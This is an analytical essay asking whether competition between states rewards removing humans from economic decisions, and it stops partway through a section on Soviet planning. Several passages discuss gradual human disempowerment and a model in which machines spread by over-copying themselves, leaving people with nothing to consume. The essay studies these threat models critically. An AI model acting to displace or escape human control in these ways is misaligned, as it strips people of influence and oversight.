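# Does competition between states reward removing humans from economic decisions?

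## What the question asks

Economic decisions are the choices households, firms and governments make about what to produce, buy, invest in, hire for, tax and regulate. People still make most of these choices. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues noted in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that software makes a small share of them, in product recommendation, trading and logistics. Artificial intelligence (AI) widens the range that machines could take over. States compete for wealth and power, and writers on AI and politics disagree about whether that competition will push governments to remove people from economic decisions.

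Calder and Maren are two imaginary rival states of equal size. Calder's law requires a named person to approve every large investment, hiring and purchasing decision. Maren has no such law, and most of its companies and ministries let AI systems commit money, pick staff and award contracts. A bank in Calder takes three weeks to approve a factory loan that a bank in Maren grants in an afternoon, but Calder's loan officers stop some bad loans that go through in Maren.

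The cost of human involvement is the output, speed or growth that a state gives up by keeping people in decisions that machines could take. Small differences in this cost compound. Suppose Calder grows at 2% a year. If Maren grows at 2.5%, its economy will be about 16% larger than Calder's after thirty years, a disadvantage Calder could survive. If Maren grows at 4%, its economy will be about 79% larger, and it could outspend Calder on weapons, research and foreign aid without straining its budget. If Calder's loan officers prevent enough losses, however, the cost is negative and Calder pulls ahead. Much of the dispute is about how large this cost is, and even whether it is positive or negative.

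### Work, decisions and influence

"Removing humans" can mean that machines do the work, that machines make the decisions, or that citizens lose influence over the economy. People often switch between these meanings, but each of these changes can happen without the other two.

At a container port in Calder, cranes and trucks might run without crews while managers still decide which shipping lines to serve, what to charge and whether to build another berth. Economists call it automation when a machine replaces a person in a task and augmentation when it makes the person better at it. The port would have automated the crane drivers' work and augmented a manager who consults a traffic forecast before setting prices. Both changes affect work but leave the authority to decide with the managers. Citizens also keep their influence if they own the port through a public fund and elect the government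 that oversees it.

A firm can hand decisions to machines and still employ people to do the work. Software in a Maren warehouse could choose whom to hire, set the shifts and order the stock, while several thousand people lift the boxes. This is delegation, because the firm has given the software authority to decide and isn't just using it for advice or labour. Kulveit and colleagues include hiring, investment and the choice of suppliers among the decisions businesses may hand over. The warehouse workers still earn wages and pay tax on them. They can strike, and they can vote for a party that promises to bring Calder's law to Maren.

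Influence is different again, because citizens hold it in several capacities. Workers can withhold their labour, taxpayers supply money the government would miss, owners draw an income from capital and have some say in its use, and voters choose the people who write the rules. Citizens can lose all of this influence without any automation. In a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends little on taxing its citizens' work, a ruling family could sell the oil, hire foreigners to pump it and make every decision itself. Most citizens would then have very little influence, even though humans still did all the work and made all the decisions.

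So a rule like Calder's protects less than it may appear to. It ensures that some human judges each decision but doesn't specify which humans or whom they answer to, so a dictator who personally signs each investment satisfies it. Conversely, a democracy might vote to delegate many decisions, tax the proceeds and keep the power to reverse the arrangement.

The three may well be linked in practice. "Gradual disempowerment" is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and state as machines replace people in them, without any sudden takeover. Those who warn of it think people gradually lose that influence once they no longer do the work or make the decisions. That is a causal claim, so it needs an argument and can't be settled by definition.

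### How much a machine decides

Delegation also comes in degrees. A human is *in the loop* when they must approve a decision before it takes effect. For example, a loan officer is in the loop if a model recommends business loans but the officer must sign before the bank pays out. The bank then can't make these loans while the officer is out sick.

A human is *on the loop* when a machine decides and acts while a person watches and can intervene. For example, an investment fund might let a program buy and sell bonds all day while a trader monitors it and can halt it. This reverses the default, because the trades go through if the trader does nothing. The fund loses almost no speed, but the safeguard depends on the trader noticing trouble in time to stop it.

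Under *full delegation*, the machine decides and nobody watches the individual decisions. A supermarket chain's software might reorder milk and bread for nine hundred shops overnight, with managers looking only at the monthly figures. People still set the software's targets and can switch it off, but they act on the system as a whole and after the fact.

These labels describe who has formal authority, which is a poor guide to who actually decides. A loan officer who must sign 400 applications in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. She is legally in the loop, but she will probably approve whatever the model recommends. The bank then pays her salary and waits for her signature while getting little of her judgement. Comparing Calder and Maren requires knowing what the approvers in Calder do with each file.

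The degrees also matter for the larger question, because competition might reward one step and not the next. Maren may gain a great deal by moving its bond traders from approving trades to watching them, and gain nothing more by removing the traders altogether. Competition would then favour less human involvement than Calder requires, but would still leave people with a role.

### Emulation and elimination

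States compete for growth, tax revenue, capital that could go elsewhere and military strength. These reinforce one another because a larger economy yields more revenue, revenue pays for arms, and investors prefer places that are growing and secure. Besides slower growth, governments fear that falling behind will expose them to attack and coercion, weaken their bargaining position and reduce their influence, as Milner and Solstad write in *Technological Change and the International System*.

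Explanations of how such competition shapes states usually start with Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz, an American political scientist, described the international system as anarchic, meaning that no authority stands above states to enforce agreements or rescue those in trouble. Each state must therefore look after itself. Leaders can ignore this, but their states are likely to suffer if they do. Over time, the system therefore favours some practices over others, even if no one planned the result.

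That can happen in two ways. In *emulation*, a state copies a rival's practice because it fears falling behind. For example, Calder's finance minister sees Maren building factories, concludes that the approval law is holding Calder back and persuades parliament to repeal it. In *elimination*, a practice disappears because the states that kept it were conquered, absorbed or made dependent. In this case, Calder keeps its law but becomes so much weaker than Maren that Maren can dictate Calder's policies, including the approval law.

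Emulation depends on what leaders believe. If Maren's boom really comes from a new gas field, Calder may still blame its own loan officers and dismiss them, and the practice will spread even though it didn't cause the boom. Copying can also go the other way. After a spectacular crash, Maren's government might copy Calder. Elimination requires a real difference in performance, large and lasting enough to decide which states keep control of their own affairs. It is also slow, and leaders who see it coming will usually try emulation first. Evidence that governments are copying a practice therefore does not by itself show that the practice works.

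The political scientist Allan Dafoe applied this kind of reasoning to technology in his 2015 paper "On Technological Determinism". Technological determinism is a family of claims that technology develops along its own paths and shapes society. Its critics, the social constructivists, study how particular people came to build and adopt particular machines, and they find choices, disputes and abandoned designs rather than technology following its own path. Dafoe proposed a mechanism he called military–economic adaptationism, in which economic and military competition narrows the range of technologies and social arrangements that can last.

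He put the idea more plainly in a February 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. An old argument against determinism holds that technology opens a door but forces no one to walk through it. Dafoe accepted the image and added that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". He explained that many groups can ignore a new technology, but once one group gains an advantage by using it, the rest must eventually adopt it or lose their resources to the fitter group.

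That short account depends on several conditions. At least one group has to adopt the technology. Using it has to bring a military or economic advantage, so a technology that people merely enjoy would not spread in this way. That advantage has to affect the other groups, through trade, war or the movement of capital, before they can shield themselves. The "eventually" in the account may also mean a long time.

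The 2015 paper adds a condition about scale, which Dafoe considers the most prominent one. Constructivists and determinists can both be right, because they look at history on different scales. Someone sitting in on one committee meeting in Calder will see people with interests and ideas who could have voted otherwise. Someone comparing fifty states over a century may see approval laws like Calder's disappear almost everywhere, or survive almost everywhere, whatever any one committee wanted. The mechanism is meant for the second kind of observation, so it does not imply that Calder's parliament has no choice this year.

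Constructivists worry that talk of inevitability stops citizens from believing they could choose something else and gives decision-makers an excuse. Dafoe replies in the 80,000 Hours interview that people who want to change history need to know where structural pressures will work against them, or they will waste their effort. Both points seem right. A minister who says that competition left no alternative is making a factual claim that others can check.

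Dafoe's mechanism also doesn't settle whether removing people from decisions is advantageous, which is what Calder and Maren disagree about. It explains only why an advantageous practice would spread. An advantageous practice need not be good for people, and competition can reward one that most of those living under it would have refused. Dafoe's own example is the agricultural revolution, which evidence suggests left the median person less healthy for a long stretch of history.

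### Rivalry between states and rivalry between firms

Much of the writing on this subject doesn't distinguish competition between businesses from competition between states. Kulveit and colleagues, for example, expect "decision-makers at all levels" to face pressure to reduce human involvement, which covers both a shop owner and a head of government. The pressures on the two differ a good deal.

Suppose Calder repeals its law, and two furniture makers there compete for the same customers. One lets software choose its suppliers and cuts its prices, while the other keeps a purchasing department and loses sales, perhaps within the year. This is competition between firms, and Calder's government can change its terms. If parliament restores the law for everyone, both firms have to pay for a purchasing department and neither can gain an advantage by going without one.

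The country still bears the cost, however. It now appears at the border, where Calder's furniture competes with Maren's, and in the capital markets, where investors compare returns, and it may also appear in the defence budget. Calder can put a tariff on imported chairs, but the two states compete without a shared parliament that could impose the same law on both.

One way to separate the effects of competition between states from those of competition between firms is to imagine a world with a single government. Firms would still undercut one another, and managers would still want to save on salaries, so any pressure to remove people that remained in that world would not come from competition between states. The opposite case is a world of two hostile states with no private firms. If their planning ministries would still race to let machines allocate steel and labour, the pressure there comes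 from rivalry between the states.

Firms also fail far more often than states do. Waltz made this point himself, though he borrowed much of his reasoning from market economics. A market can eliminate a bad purchasing method by bankrupting the firms that use it, but badly run states often last for generations. Evidence that firms with human approvers lose out to firms without them is relevant to Calder's problem, but it cannot show that the same will happen to Calder.

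### Where the positions part

There are three main answers. The first is that states that let machines make economic decisions and rely less on their citizens will grow faster and become militarily stronger than other states, which will have to follow them or decline. The second is that such states will make worse decisions and lose the effort, revenue and loyalty that made them strong, so rivals that keep people involved will overtake them. The third is that the pressure from competition is too weak or too mixed to determine the outcome, and governments will keep as much human involvement as their politics and their agreements with one another allow.

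People who hold these views disagree on four points:

1. *Whether rivalry speeds adoption.* If governments take up new machines at much the same pace whether or not they face strong rivals, then competition between states explains little, and the pressure has to come from firms or from politics at home.

2. *Whether human deciders help or hurt.* This is the sign of the cost of human involvement. The answer could differ between a bond trade and a decision to build a railway, and between an approver who reads the file and one who only signs it.

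3. *Whether citizens' involvement still pays.* A state could delegate most decisions and still draw strength from citizens who work, pay taxes and support it. Or it could keep human officials in every post and find that it no longer needs the public.

4. *Whether states can agree.* Calder and Maren might both prefer to keep people in charge and still drop their approvers, each for fear that the other will do so first. An agreement could remove that fear if each side could check that the other was keeping to it. An inspector can easily confirm that a signature is on the contract, but it is much harder to find out whether the person who signed it decided anything.

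## The case that competition rewards removing people

The argument for the first answer is a chain of four claims, most of which come from Kulveit and colleagues. In its strongest form it runs:

1. Machines come to make economic decisions faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale than people do, and at least as well.
2. Any step that waits for a person's approval then slows the whole process.
3. States that accept this delay fall behind states that don't.
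4. States that fall behind copy their rivals or lose influence.

If all four are true, people will end up making fewer decisions, whether through emulation or through elimination.

The argument depends on the condition "at least as well", because without it, involving humans could be a net benefit. The argument doesn't require machines to disobey anyone. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, argued in an interview with Robert Wiblin that ordinary competition would produce a race to the bottom even if every person's AI served that person faithfully.

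### From firms to states

Kulveit and colleagues develop the argument most fully for firms. A company that lets software choose its investments and suppliers can respond to the market sooner than one that waits for managers, so strict human oversight puts a company at a disadvantage. A company can also copy a good purchasing program for the price of more computing power, whereas training another good manager takes years. Finally, employing people brings payroll taxes and legal obligations that using machines doesn't. Calder's parliament could remove that last advantage by taxing machines, but it couldn't do much about software's speed or how easily it can be copied.

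Kulveit and colleagues write far less about states than about firms. Their short passage on geopolitical competition mostly applies the same reasoning to governments: a state that holds back from AI while its rivals use it will fall behind them. They don't estimate how far behind, or separate the gain from using AI at all from the extra gain of removing the people who approve its decisions. That distinction matters for Calder, whose law allows any amount of AI as long as a named person signs. When they discussed the paper on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked for "a bit more concreteness" in its scenarios and empirical claims, and one of them replied sympathetically.

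Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) discuss rivalry between states at greater length in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Like Waltz, they start from an anarchic world, but they expect AI to change what makes a state powerful. A state's influence used to depend on its wealth and population. AI agents that do skilled work would turn capital into labour, so power would come to depend on how capable a state's AI systems are and how many advanced chips it has to run them. A small country with enough chips could, in principle, out-produce a much larger one.

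Hendrycks and colleagues argue separately that businesses that refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind those that do. AI-run operations then set a pace that only more AI can match, and people lose the skills they would need to take back control. At that point "replacing human managers with AI decision-makers seems inevitable". For armed forces, they tie this directly to competition between states, because rivals would outmatch a military without AI and governments therefore have to rely on it. They don't make this connection for the civilian economy, where they discuss states in relation to chips and labour, and handing over decisions in relation to firms. They don't say that slow firms would make a state weak. They also list meaningful human control over military command among the problems that governments should work on, which suggests that they don't regard its loss as certain.

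*Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026), a paper on trade policy, suggests one way to supply the missing step. Factories that need few workers can move more easily between countries, so a state that taxes or regulates AI may lose production to one with laxer rules. Calder's furniture makers might put up with the approval law as long as they need Calder's carpenters. Once they don't, they could leave for Maren even if the approvals cost them fairly little. The paper also includes a reason to doubt that Calder would give in. If AI makes countries much richer, voters may care less about further output and more about keeping people in charge of important decisions. The import certificates in the paper's title are meant to help governments act on that preference.

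### What an approval costs in time

The delay in premise 2 follows a simple formula, which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. Suppose that a share *h* of a process stays at human speed and machines do the rest *k* times faster. The process as a whole then speeds up by

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*).

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI researcher that works at about 100 times the pace of a human. With *k* = 100, the formula gives:

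| Share of the process at human speed | Speed-up of the whole process |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 2 times |
| 10% | about 9 times |
| 1% | about 50 times |
| 0% | 100 times |

Suppose that planning a new factory used to take 100 days in both Calder and Maren, including ten days for approvals. Machines then cut the other 90 days of work to 0.9 days. Calder, where people still handle approvals, now needs 10.9 days. Maren, which has given approvals to machines as well, needs one. Calder plans factories nine times faster than it used to but still takes almost eleven times as long as Maren. Its approvals still take ten days, but they now make up 92% of the total time, up from 10%. Even if Calder cut approvals to a single day, it would need about twice as long as Maren.

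The gap also widens as machines get faster. Calder takes 1 + *h*(*k* − 1) times as long as Maren. With a human share of 10%, that is 1.9 times as long when machines are ten times faster than people, and about 101 times as long when they are a thousand times faster. An approval law that slows Calder only a little this year could therefore slow it far more later, even if the law stays the same. This is the best reason to take the argument seriously even if the delay from human approval seems small today.

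The formula assumes, however, that every decision waits for its own approval and that everything else waits for that decision. Calder could avoid much of the delay in three ways:

- *Run approvals in parallel.* Machines can start planning the next factory while an officer reads the file on the last one. Each plan still takes 10.9 days, but Calder can finish as many plans as it has officers to read them. The cost of human involvement is then mostly a wage bill.
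- *Approve a sample.* If officers check one file in twenty at random, the average time falls to about 1.5 days.
- *Approve only the large decisions.* If officers read the largest twentieth of the files, the average is again about 1.5 days, and those files may contain most of the money.

Dividing the work among more people doesn't help much when each decision depends on the one before. When two companies' machines bargain over a contract, each offer answers the last, so the companies can't divide the offers among twenty officers. Bond trading and auctions are similar. The delay argument is strongest for rapid exchanges like these and weaker for a bank with a thousand unrelated loan applications.

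People aren't the only slow part of an economy. Suppose half the time in a project goes on construction that machines can't hurry, 10% goes on approvals, and machines do the rest 100 times faster. The project then finishes about 1.7 times faster. Handing the approvals to machines too raises that only to about 2.0. Hendrycks and colleagues allow for a similar limit when they consider 10,000 copies of their fast AI researcher that together speed up AI development only tenfold. By the formula, leaving 9% of the work at human speed would be enough to hold the speed-up to ten, but so would spending 9% of the time waiting for experiments, and removing people wouldn't make those finish sooner.

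Finally, speeding up a process doesn't necessarily make an economy grow faster. If a factory takes two years to build, getting the loan three weeks earlier saves time equal to about 3% of the construction period. Maren's lead will grow quickly only if each decision's results feed into the next, as they may in research, where one discovery makes another possible.

### Whether states that fall behind copy or decline

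According to premises 3 and 4, a slow economy makes a state weak. *National Power After AI* (Daniels and Chang, 2021) is useful here, although its findings are more mixed than the argument needs. Daniels and Chang, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, propose what they call an evolutionary view of competition. A major innovation resembles a change in the environment. It makes some of a state's existing traits more valuable and others less, and states gain or lose power according to how well they adapt.

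They expect population, among other traits, to matter less. As machines take over routine mental work and some fighting, military planners may count autonomous systems and chips the way they once counted soldiers and young recruits. They also expect organisations to use AI "despite substantial design and security issues" because it is so valuable.

But Daniels and Chang expect scientists and engineers to matter more, because AI tools multiply what they can do. They also doubt that AI will make central planning work. The usual objection to planning a complex economy is that the calculations are intractable, and they think corruption and ordinary organisational problems will keep AI from changing that, although better information might make government interventions less damaging. In their account, the state that gains most needs fewer clerks and soldiers and more researchers. This changes which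 people the state depends on, but it doesn't imply that the state would gain by dropping human approval of investments.

Their historical examples also show that copying can be uneven. Napoleon's mass armies won a series of major victories, yet many European states didn't adopt them, because such armies threatened the hierarchy in their own militaries. The US Air Force wanted to concentrate on crewed bombers until President Eisenhower pushed it to adopt intercontinental missiles. In both cases, people whose positions depended on the old practice resisted the new one despite its large military advantages. Calder's loan officers would probably resist too.

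A state can also remain dangerous with a much smaller economy. In 1938 Japan had roughly half the population of the United States and a tenth of its national product, but it built a navy that could challenge the American one. Japan later lost the war, so the example suggests that economic weakness may be slow to matter but still can in a long enough contest.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, raises a more direct objection to premise 3. It assumes for the sake of argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide variety of tasks, exists or soon will. Even then, it argues, building AGI first "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". The state would have to apply it to valuable tasks where it costs less than the alternatives, and some attempts would fail. If having AGI doesn't ensure an advantage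 over a rival without it, then it takes a further argument to show that a state using AI without human approvers would beat one using the same AI with them.

Emulation also requires rivals to pay attention to the same thing. CNAS describes AGI as a rising priority for Beijing, but not the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley. Governments that disagree about what AI is for may not copy each other's uses of it, at least until one pulls visibly ahead.

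*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, points out that people will probably compete using teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete using autonomous agents. During that period, Calder's officers could use AI to read files faster and might lose very little to Maren. Premise 1 describes a later stage, when the human on the team no longer adds enough to justify waiting for them.

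### Machines that make more machines

The most exact version of the idea that competition selects against people comes from two economists, Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*. They describe an economy that uses hardware and electricity to produce two things: more hardware, and consumption goods for people. The supply of electricity is fixed at one unit. With *H* units of hardware, total output is *F*(*H*, 1). Production uses the hardware up, so *H* units of output have to go into replacing it, and people can consume what is left:

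consumption = *F*(*H*, 1) − *H*.

Adding hardware increases consumption at first. But the same electricity is spread across more machines, and eventually another machine adds less output than replacing it requires. Consumption is highest just before that point.

The software in each machine has it build *r* new machines, each with a copy of the same code, before it makes any consumption goods. In the efficient economy *r* is 1, so every machine replaces itself once and makes consumption goods with the rest of its capacity. Suppose a copying error produces a machine with *r* = 1.1. It leaves eleven descendants for every ten that ordinary machines leave. Unless something stops them, its descendants become more and more common and people have less and less to consume. This type spreads because it makes more copies of itself, whether or not the machines want anything.

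Whether the market stops them depends on what buyers can see. Ely and Szentes consider three cases:

- *Buyers can read the code perfectly.* Machines with different code sell at different prices. The price of machines that make too many copies can fall to zero, at which point a firm loses money by running one at full power and gives it less electricity. It then makes no more copies than an ordinary machine, so the efficient economy can be stable.
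- *Buyers know nothing about the code.* All machines sell at one price and get the same electricity, so the ones that make extra copies spread. The only stable outcome is an economy in which machines produce nothing but machines and people consume nothing.
- *Buyers see an imperfect measure of how many machines each machine made.* The outcome with zero consumption is again the only stable one, however accurate the measure is, as long as it isn't perfect.

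A small calculation shows why the last result holds. Suppose the measure is never wrong by more than a tenth of a machine, its errors become steadily rarer towards that limit, and buyers destroy the offspring of every machine whose reading is too high to come from an ordinary one. A machine with *r* = 1.1 is detected half the time, so it leaves only 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55 surviving copies on average and dies out. A machine with *r* = 1.01 is detected only 0.5% of the time, so it leaves 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, copies and spreads. Making a deviation ten times smaller cuts its advantage to a tenth but its risk of detection to a hundredth, so some deviation is always small enough to spread.

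The proof requires the likelihood of an error to fall smoothly with its size, as it does here. If every error up to a tenth of a machine were equally likely, the machine with *r* = 1.01 would give itself away 5% of the time and leave about 0.96 copies. The proof would then no longer show that the efficient economy is unstable.

In Ely and Szentes's model, people control the electricity and firms can unplug any machine, but people can still end up with nothing. This suggests that an off switch may not protect people. But the model begins after firms have let machines decide how to divide output, so it doesn't show that firms, let alone states, gain by handing over that decision. It also assumes that people can't edit the software, and it doesn't predict how long the process would take.

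The result may even reverse when the competitors are states instead of firms. Consumption in the model is everything left over after the machines have replaced themselves, so when it reaches zero, nothing is left for schools, pensions or warships. If Maren let competition between its machines push it towards this outcome while Calder kept *r* at 1, Calder would have the larger surplus to spend on defence, and Maren would be at a disadvantage in competition between states. But if the machines could double as weapons, Maren would have more of them and might win. Governments can also inspect machines, ban them or limit their electricity across a whole country, which no single firm in the model can do.

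Firms can also benefit in a more familiar way from something that harms their country. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), each firm that automates saves on wages but removes some of the income that people spend at every other firm. Each firm counts its own savings and ignores most of the lost demand, so together firms automate more than is good for the economy. The model is deliberately simple, with one sector, one period and identical firms, and it concerns work rather than decisions. But if it is roughly right, firms' strong incentives to automate don't show that the country gains when they do. Maren's companies might be replacing people at a rate that makes Maren weaker.

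Selection doesn't always work against people, either. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model families of AI systems that share the same code and infrastructure, so one fault can disable a whole family. Each system can use some of its resources to help people or all of them to copy itself. Helping slows a family's growth in normal times, but after a shared failure people may choose to restore the systems that helped them, so a family with no helpful members may not recover. Over many generations, selection can favour a mixture of helping and copying.

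This protection depends on people being good enough at telling which systems helped them, and on the systems needing people in order to recover. If people's judgement is too poor, or if the systems can mostly repair themselves, selection favours no help at all. Lo and Zhao expect both conditions to weaken. AI families can invest in repairing themselves, and as the number of systems grows, a limited amount of human help has to cover more of them. Rewarding helpful systems also takes effort, and people who don't make that effort still share the benefit, so fewer may bother. Even if systems still give people some help, it may be too little to keep the human population from shrinking.

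Ely and Szentes are more pessimistic than Lo and Zhao, but the results of both models depend heavily on how well people can tell good machines from bad ones. Calder therefore has a reason to keep approvers who study the files, but very little reason to keep those who only sign them.

Neither model contains states. *The Global Transition*, a working paper on ageing and economic power, comes closer. It divides more than 150 countries into 17 regions, lets capital move between them and has each country decide every year whether to adopt the latest automation technology. But these countries choose how to produce goods. To test premise 3, a model would have to let countries choose how many human approvals to keep, and then let stronger rivals exploit those that chose badly.

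### From fewer deciders to less influence

Some writers in 2026 extend the argument to conclude that citizens will lose their influence over the state. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a feedback loop that would strengthen premise 2 over time. Each time an institution bypasses people, it loses some of its ability to exercise judgement. The remaining approvers get less practice, so their approval becomes less worth waiting for, and the institution has more reason to bypass them again. Eventually people still have votes and formal authority but no real power. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) adds that governments that depend on AI taxes would become like rentier states, with little reason to look after their citizens.

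*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, replies that people will retain the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because people who worry about disempowerment also expect voting to survive, but doubt that it will still change anything. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the better answer that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority, as shareholders do with managers and parliaments do with central banks. Permanent disempowerment would require people to lose both their influence and any realistic way of getting it back. Delegation could lead to this only in combination with something else, such as the loss of skill that the account of policy myopia describes. That loss is plausible, but so far it is a hypothesis.

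### How well supported each premise is

Premise 1 is an empirical claim about machines that mostly don't exist yet. It is fairly safe to say that machines will be faster and easier to copy than people, at least for decisions that consist of processing information. The premise also assumes that machines will decide at least as well as people, which may be true of reordering milk long before it is true of choosing where to build a railway.

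Premise 2 has the best argument behind it, because delays add up when decisions have to wait for one another. None of the writers who make this argument has measured how much of an economy works that way.

Premise 3 is largely an assumption. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states will need chips and military AI, and the paper on import certificates gives a reason production might leave a strictly regulated country. Neither shows that a state using AI with human approval will fall behind one using AI without that approval, which is the comparison between Calder and Maren.

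Waltz and Dafoe argue for premise 4 in general terms, and we can test it against history. Some armies refused to learn from Napoleon, which suggests that copying is slower and less reliable than it would have to be for the argument to hold, although those armies did keep losing to him for years.

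## The case that competition penalises removing people

The case for removing people depends on machines deciding at least as well as the people they replace. Supporters of the second answer, that states which remove people will fall behind, expect machines to decide worse.

One argument that competition penalises removing people is that people on the spot know things a central decider can't learn. Another is that machines create more value by helping people than by replacing them. A third is that countries get ahead by spreading a technology among many skilled users. Only the third comes from a writer on rivalry between states. The other two also have to assume that a country that gets less out of its economy loses ground to other states. That link is also a weak point in the case that competition rewards removing people.

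### What the person on the spot knows

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek responded to economists who thought a planning board with enough information could run an economy. He argued that nobody ever has that information in one place. Separate people each hold a few pieces of it, and the pieces often contradict one another.

Hayek distinguished scientific knowledge from "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A committee of experts may know as much science as anyone, but it won't have the second kind of knowledge. A shipper may earn his living by knowing which cargo steamers are about to sail half empty, and a foreman may know of a machine that nobody is using this week. Hayek thought such knowledge couldn't reach a central office as statistics, because officials have to lump together things that differ in location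 or quality, and those differences may be what matters for the decision.

He concluded that the people who have this knowledge should make the decisions. They also need to know something about the rest of the economy, and they can learn enough about it from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and thousands of firms use less of it. The firms don't need to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin.

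Suppose one program in Maren's capital approves every business loan, and two bakeries with identical accounts apply. A loan officer in their town would know that the council is about to close the road outside one of them for a year. The program lacks this information, so it lends to both and loses money on one. If this happens often enough, Calder's slower banks will put their money to better use.

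But Hayek's argument is against distant decision-makers, human or not. An approver in Calder's capital who has never visited the town has no more information about the road than Maren's program has. Software that runs a single shop, tracks its stock and buys at market prices might satisfy Hayek. He admired the price system because it works without anyone consciously directing it, and he quoted Alfred Whitehead's remark that civilisation advances as people can do more things without thinking about them. His argument favours human decision-makers only if people have useful knowledge that machines can't get.

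### Whether machines can gather that knowledge

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig, economists at Stanford and Harvard, argue that AI can get much of people's local knowledge. They expect AI to turn more of this knowledge into data that a firm can copy and send, and to let a central office process far more data at once.

The argument uses a model of who should own a firm's assets. For example, a headquarters might work with two cafés, each with a manager who can put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes. A manager who owns her café could run it without headquarters, so she can bargain for more of the profit and has more reason to make the effort. If headquarters owns both cafés, she loses that option, but headquarters can coordinate the two.

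Let *λ* be the number of times more her effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of hers alone. Let *α* be the share of her effort's value that she could still realise without headquarters. Central ownership contributes *λ*/6 to her incentive, while owning the café herself contributes 1/6 + *α*/2. The fractions come from a rule that pays each party the average of what it adds, over all the orders in which the parties could join. Central ownership is therefore sure to produce more in total if

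*λ* > 1 + 3*α*.

If the person running a café could realise a fifth of its value alone, central ownership produces more only if coordination makes her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. This assumes that headquarters can obtain her knowledge. If she can't pass it on, the café is useless to headquarters without her, and local ownership always produces more, as Hayek concluded. Once AI can record what she knows, the 1.6 threshold applies again and central ownership may produce more.

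The second change matters for large firms. With *N* cafés, of which headquarters can keep track of only *K*, the condition becomes

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With a hundred cafés and the same *α* of a fifth, coordination has to multiply the value of effort by about six if headquarters can follow twenty of them, but only by about 1.2 if it can follow all hundred.

Some firms centralised decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at its headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, which biscuits to promote and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its shops by satellite from 1987, and its central managers decided what each one would stock. The four largest American retailers had less than 15% of the market in the 1970s and now have over 40%. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig consider this rise consistent with their theory, though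 it has other possible causes. These firms buy and sell at market prices, and a chain that centralises badly loses customers to its rivals. A board that plans a whole country's economy has neither market prices to consult nor rivals at home.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, points out that knowledge can also move from headquarters to local owners. A restaurant chain's headquarters has its own unwritten knowledge of marketing and supply. If AI gave that knowledge to the owner of a single restaurant, she might not need the chain. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of a firm can support broad conclusions about command economies. In his account, AI leaves more people making decisions, provided that it stays under human control and is widely available.

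Some in the AI industry side with Hayek too. The company Thinking Machines argued that a centralised intelligence would fail for the same reason as central planning, because workers privately hold the knowledge they acquire on the job. The *Wall Street Journal* reported this argument, and DBx (2026), a blogger who writes about Hayek's ideas, quoted the report.

The most detailed reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig is Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*. It describes a bank manager who meets a business owner about extending his loan and senses that something is wrong, but can't list the cues she is responding to. Someone could film thousands of such meetings and train a model on them, but they would have to choose what to record, and might keep the transcript and leave out the handshake. The manager also has her own reputation at stake and can change her questions as they talk.

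The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who argued that we know more than we can tell, used driving as an example of a skill that no theory could replace. Cosmos Institute concedes that cars now drive themselves. It replies that driving is mostly a matter of seeing and moving, whereas a banker has to interpret people's intentions. That may be true, but driving shows that machines can learn a skill from examples even if nobody can put it into words. So bankers' inability to explain their judgement is weak evidence that machines will never match it.

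A better argument is that some knowledge doesn't exist until someone acts. In 1979 Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. Akio Morita, the company's co-founder, launched the Walkman anyway, and people discovered they wanted one. A planner with perfect records of what consumers had asked for would still have missed this demand.

This is a serious problem for a single planner, however powerful its computer, but less so for a thousand machine-run firms that each try a different product and go bankrupt if nobody buys it. The Walkman shows why an economy needs many decision-makers who can be wrong independently, and customers whose reactions nobody knows in advance, though it doesn't show that the decision-makers have to be human.

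### The Soviet planned economy

The Soviet Union is the best-known test of central planning. A state committee, Gosplan, set yearly output targets and allocated materials, and ministries passed the orders down to factories. People held every post, so the Soviet record is evidence about centralising decisions, and only indirectly about giving them to machines. It is still a useful case because some of the system's critics and defenders thought its main problem was a lack of computing power.

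Outsiders had reasons to think the Soviet Union might win. Its industry grew quickly in the 1930s while Western economies were in depression, and in 1957 it launched the first satellite. The 1961 edition of Paul Samuelson's *Economics*, the leading American textbook, suggested that Soviet output might overtake American output between 1984 and 1997. In 1962 the computer scientist Victor Glushkov proposed a national computer network to run the planned economy, and, according to Cosmos Institute, the CIA set up a task force in response. Soviet growth later slowed, and the state broke up in 1991.

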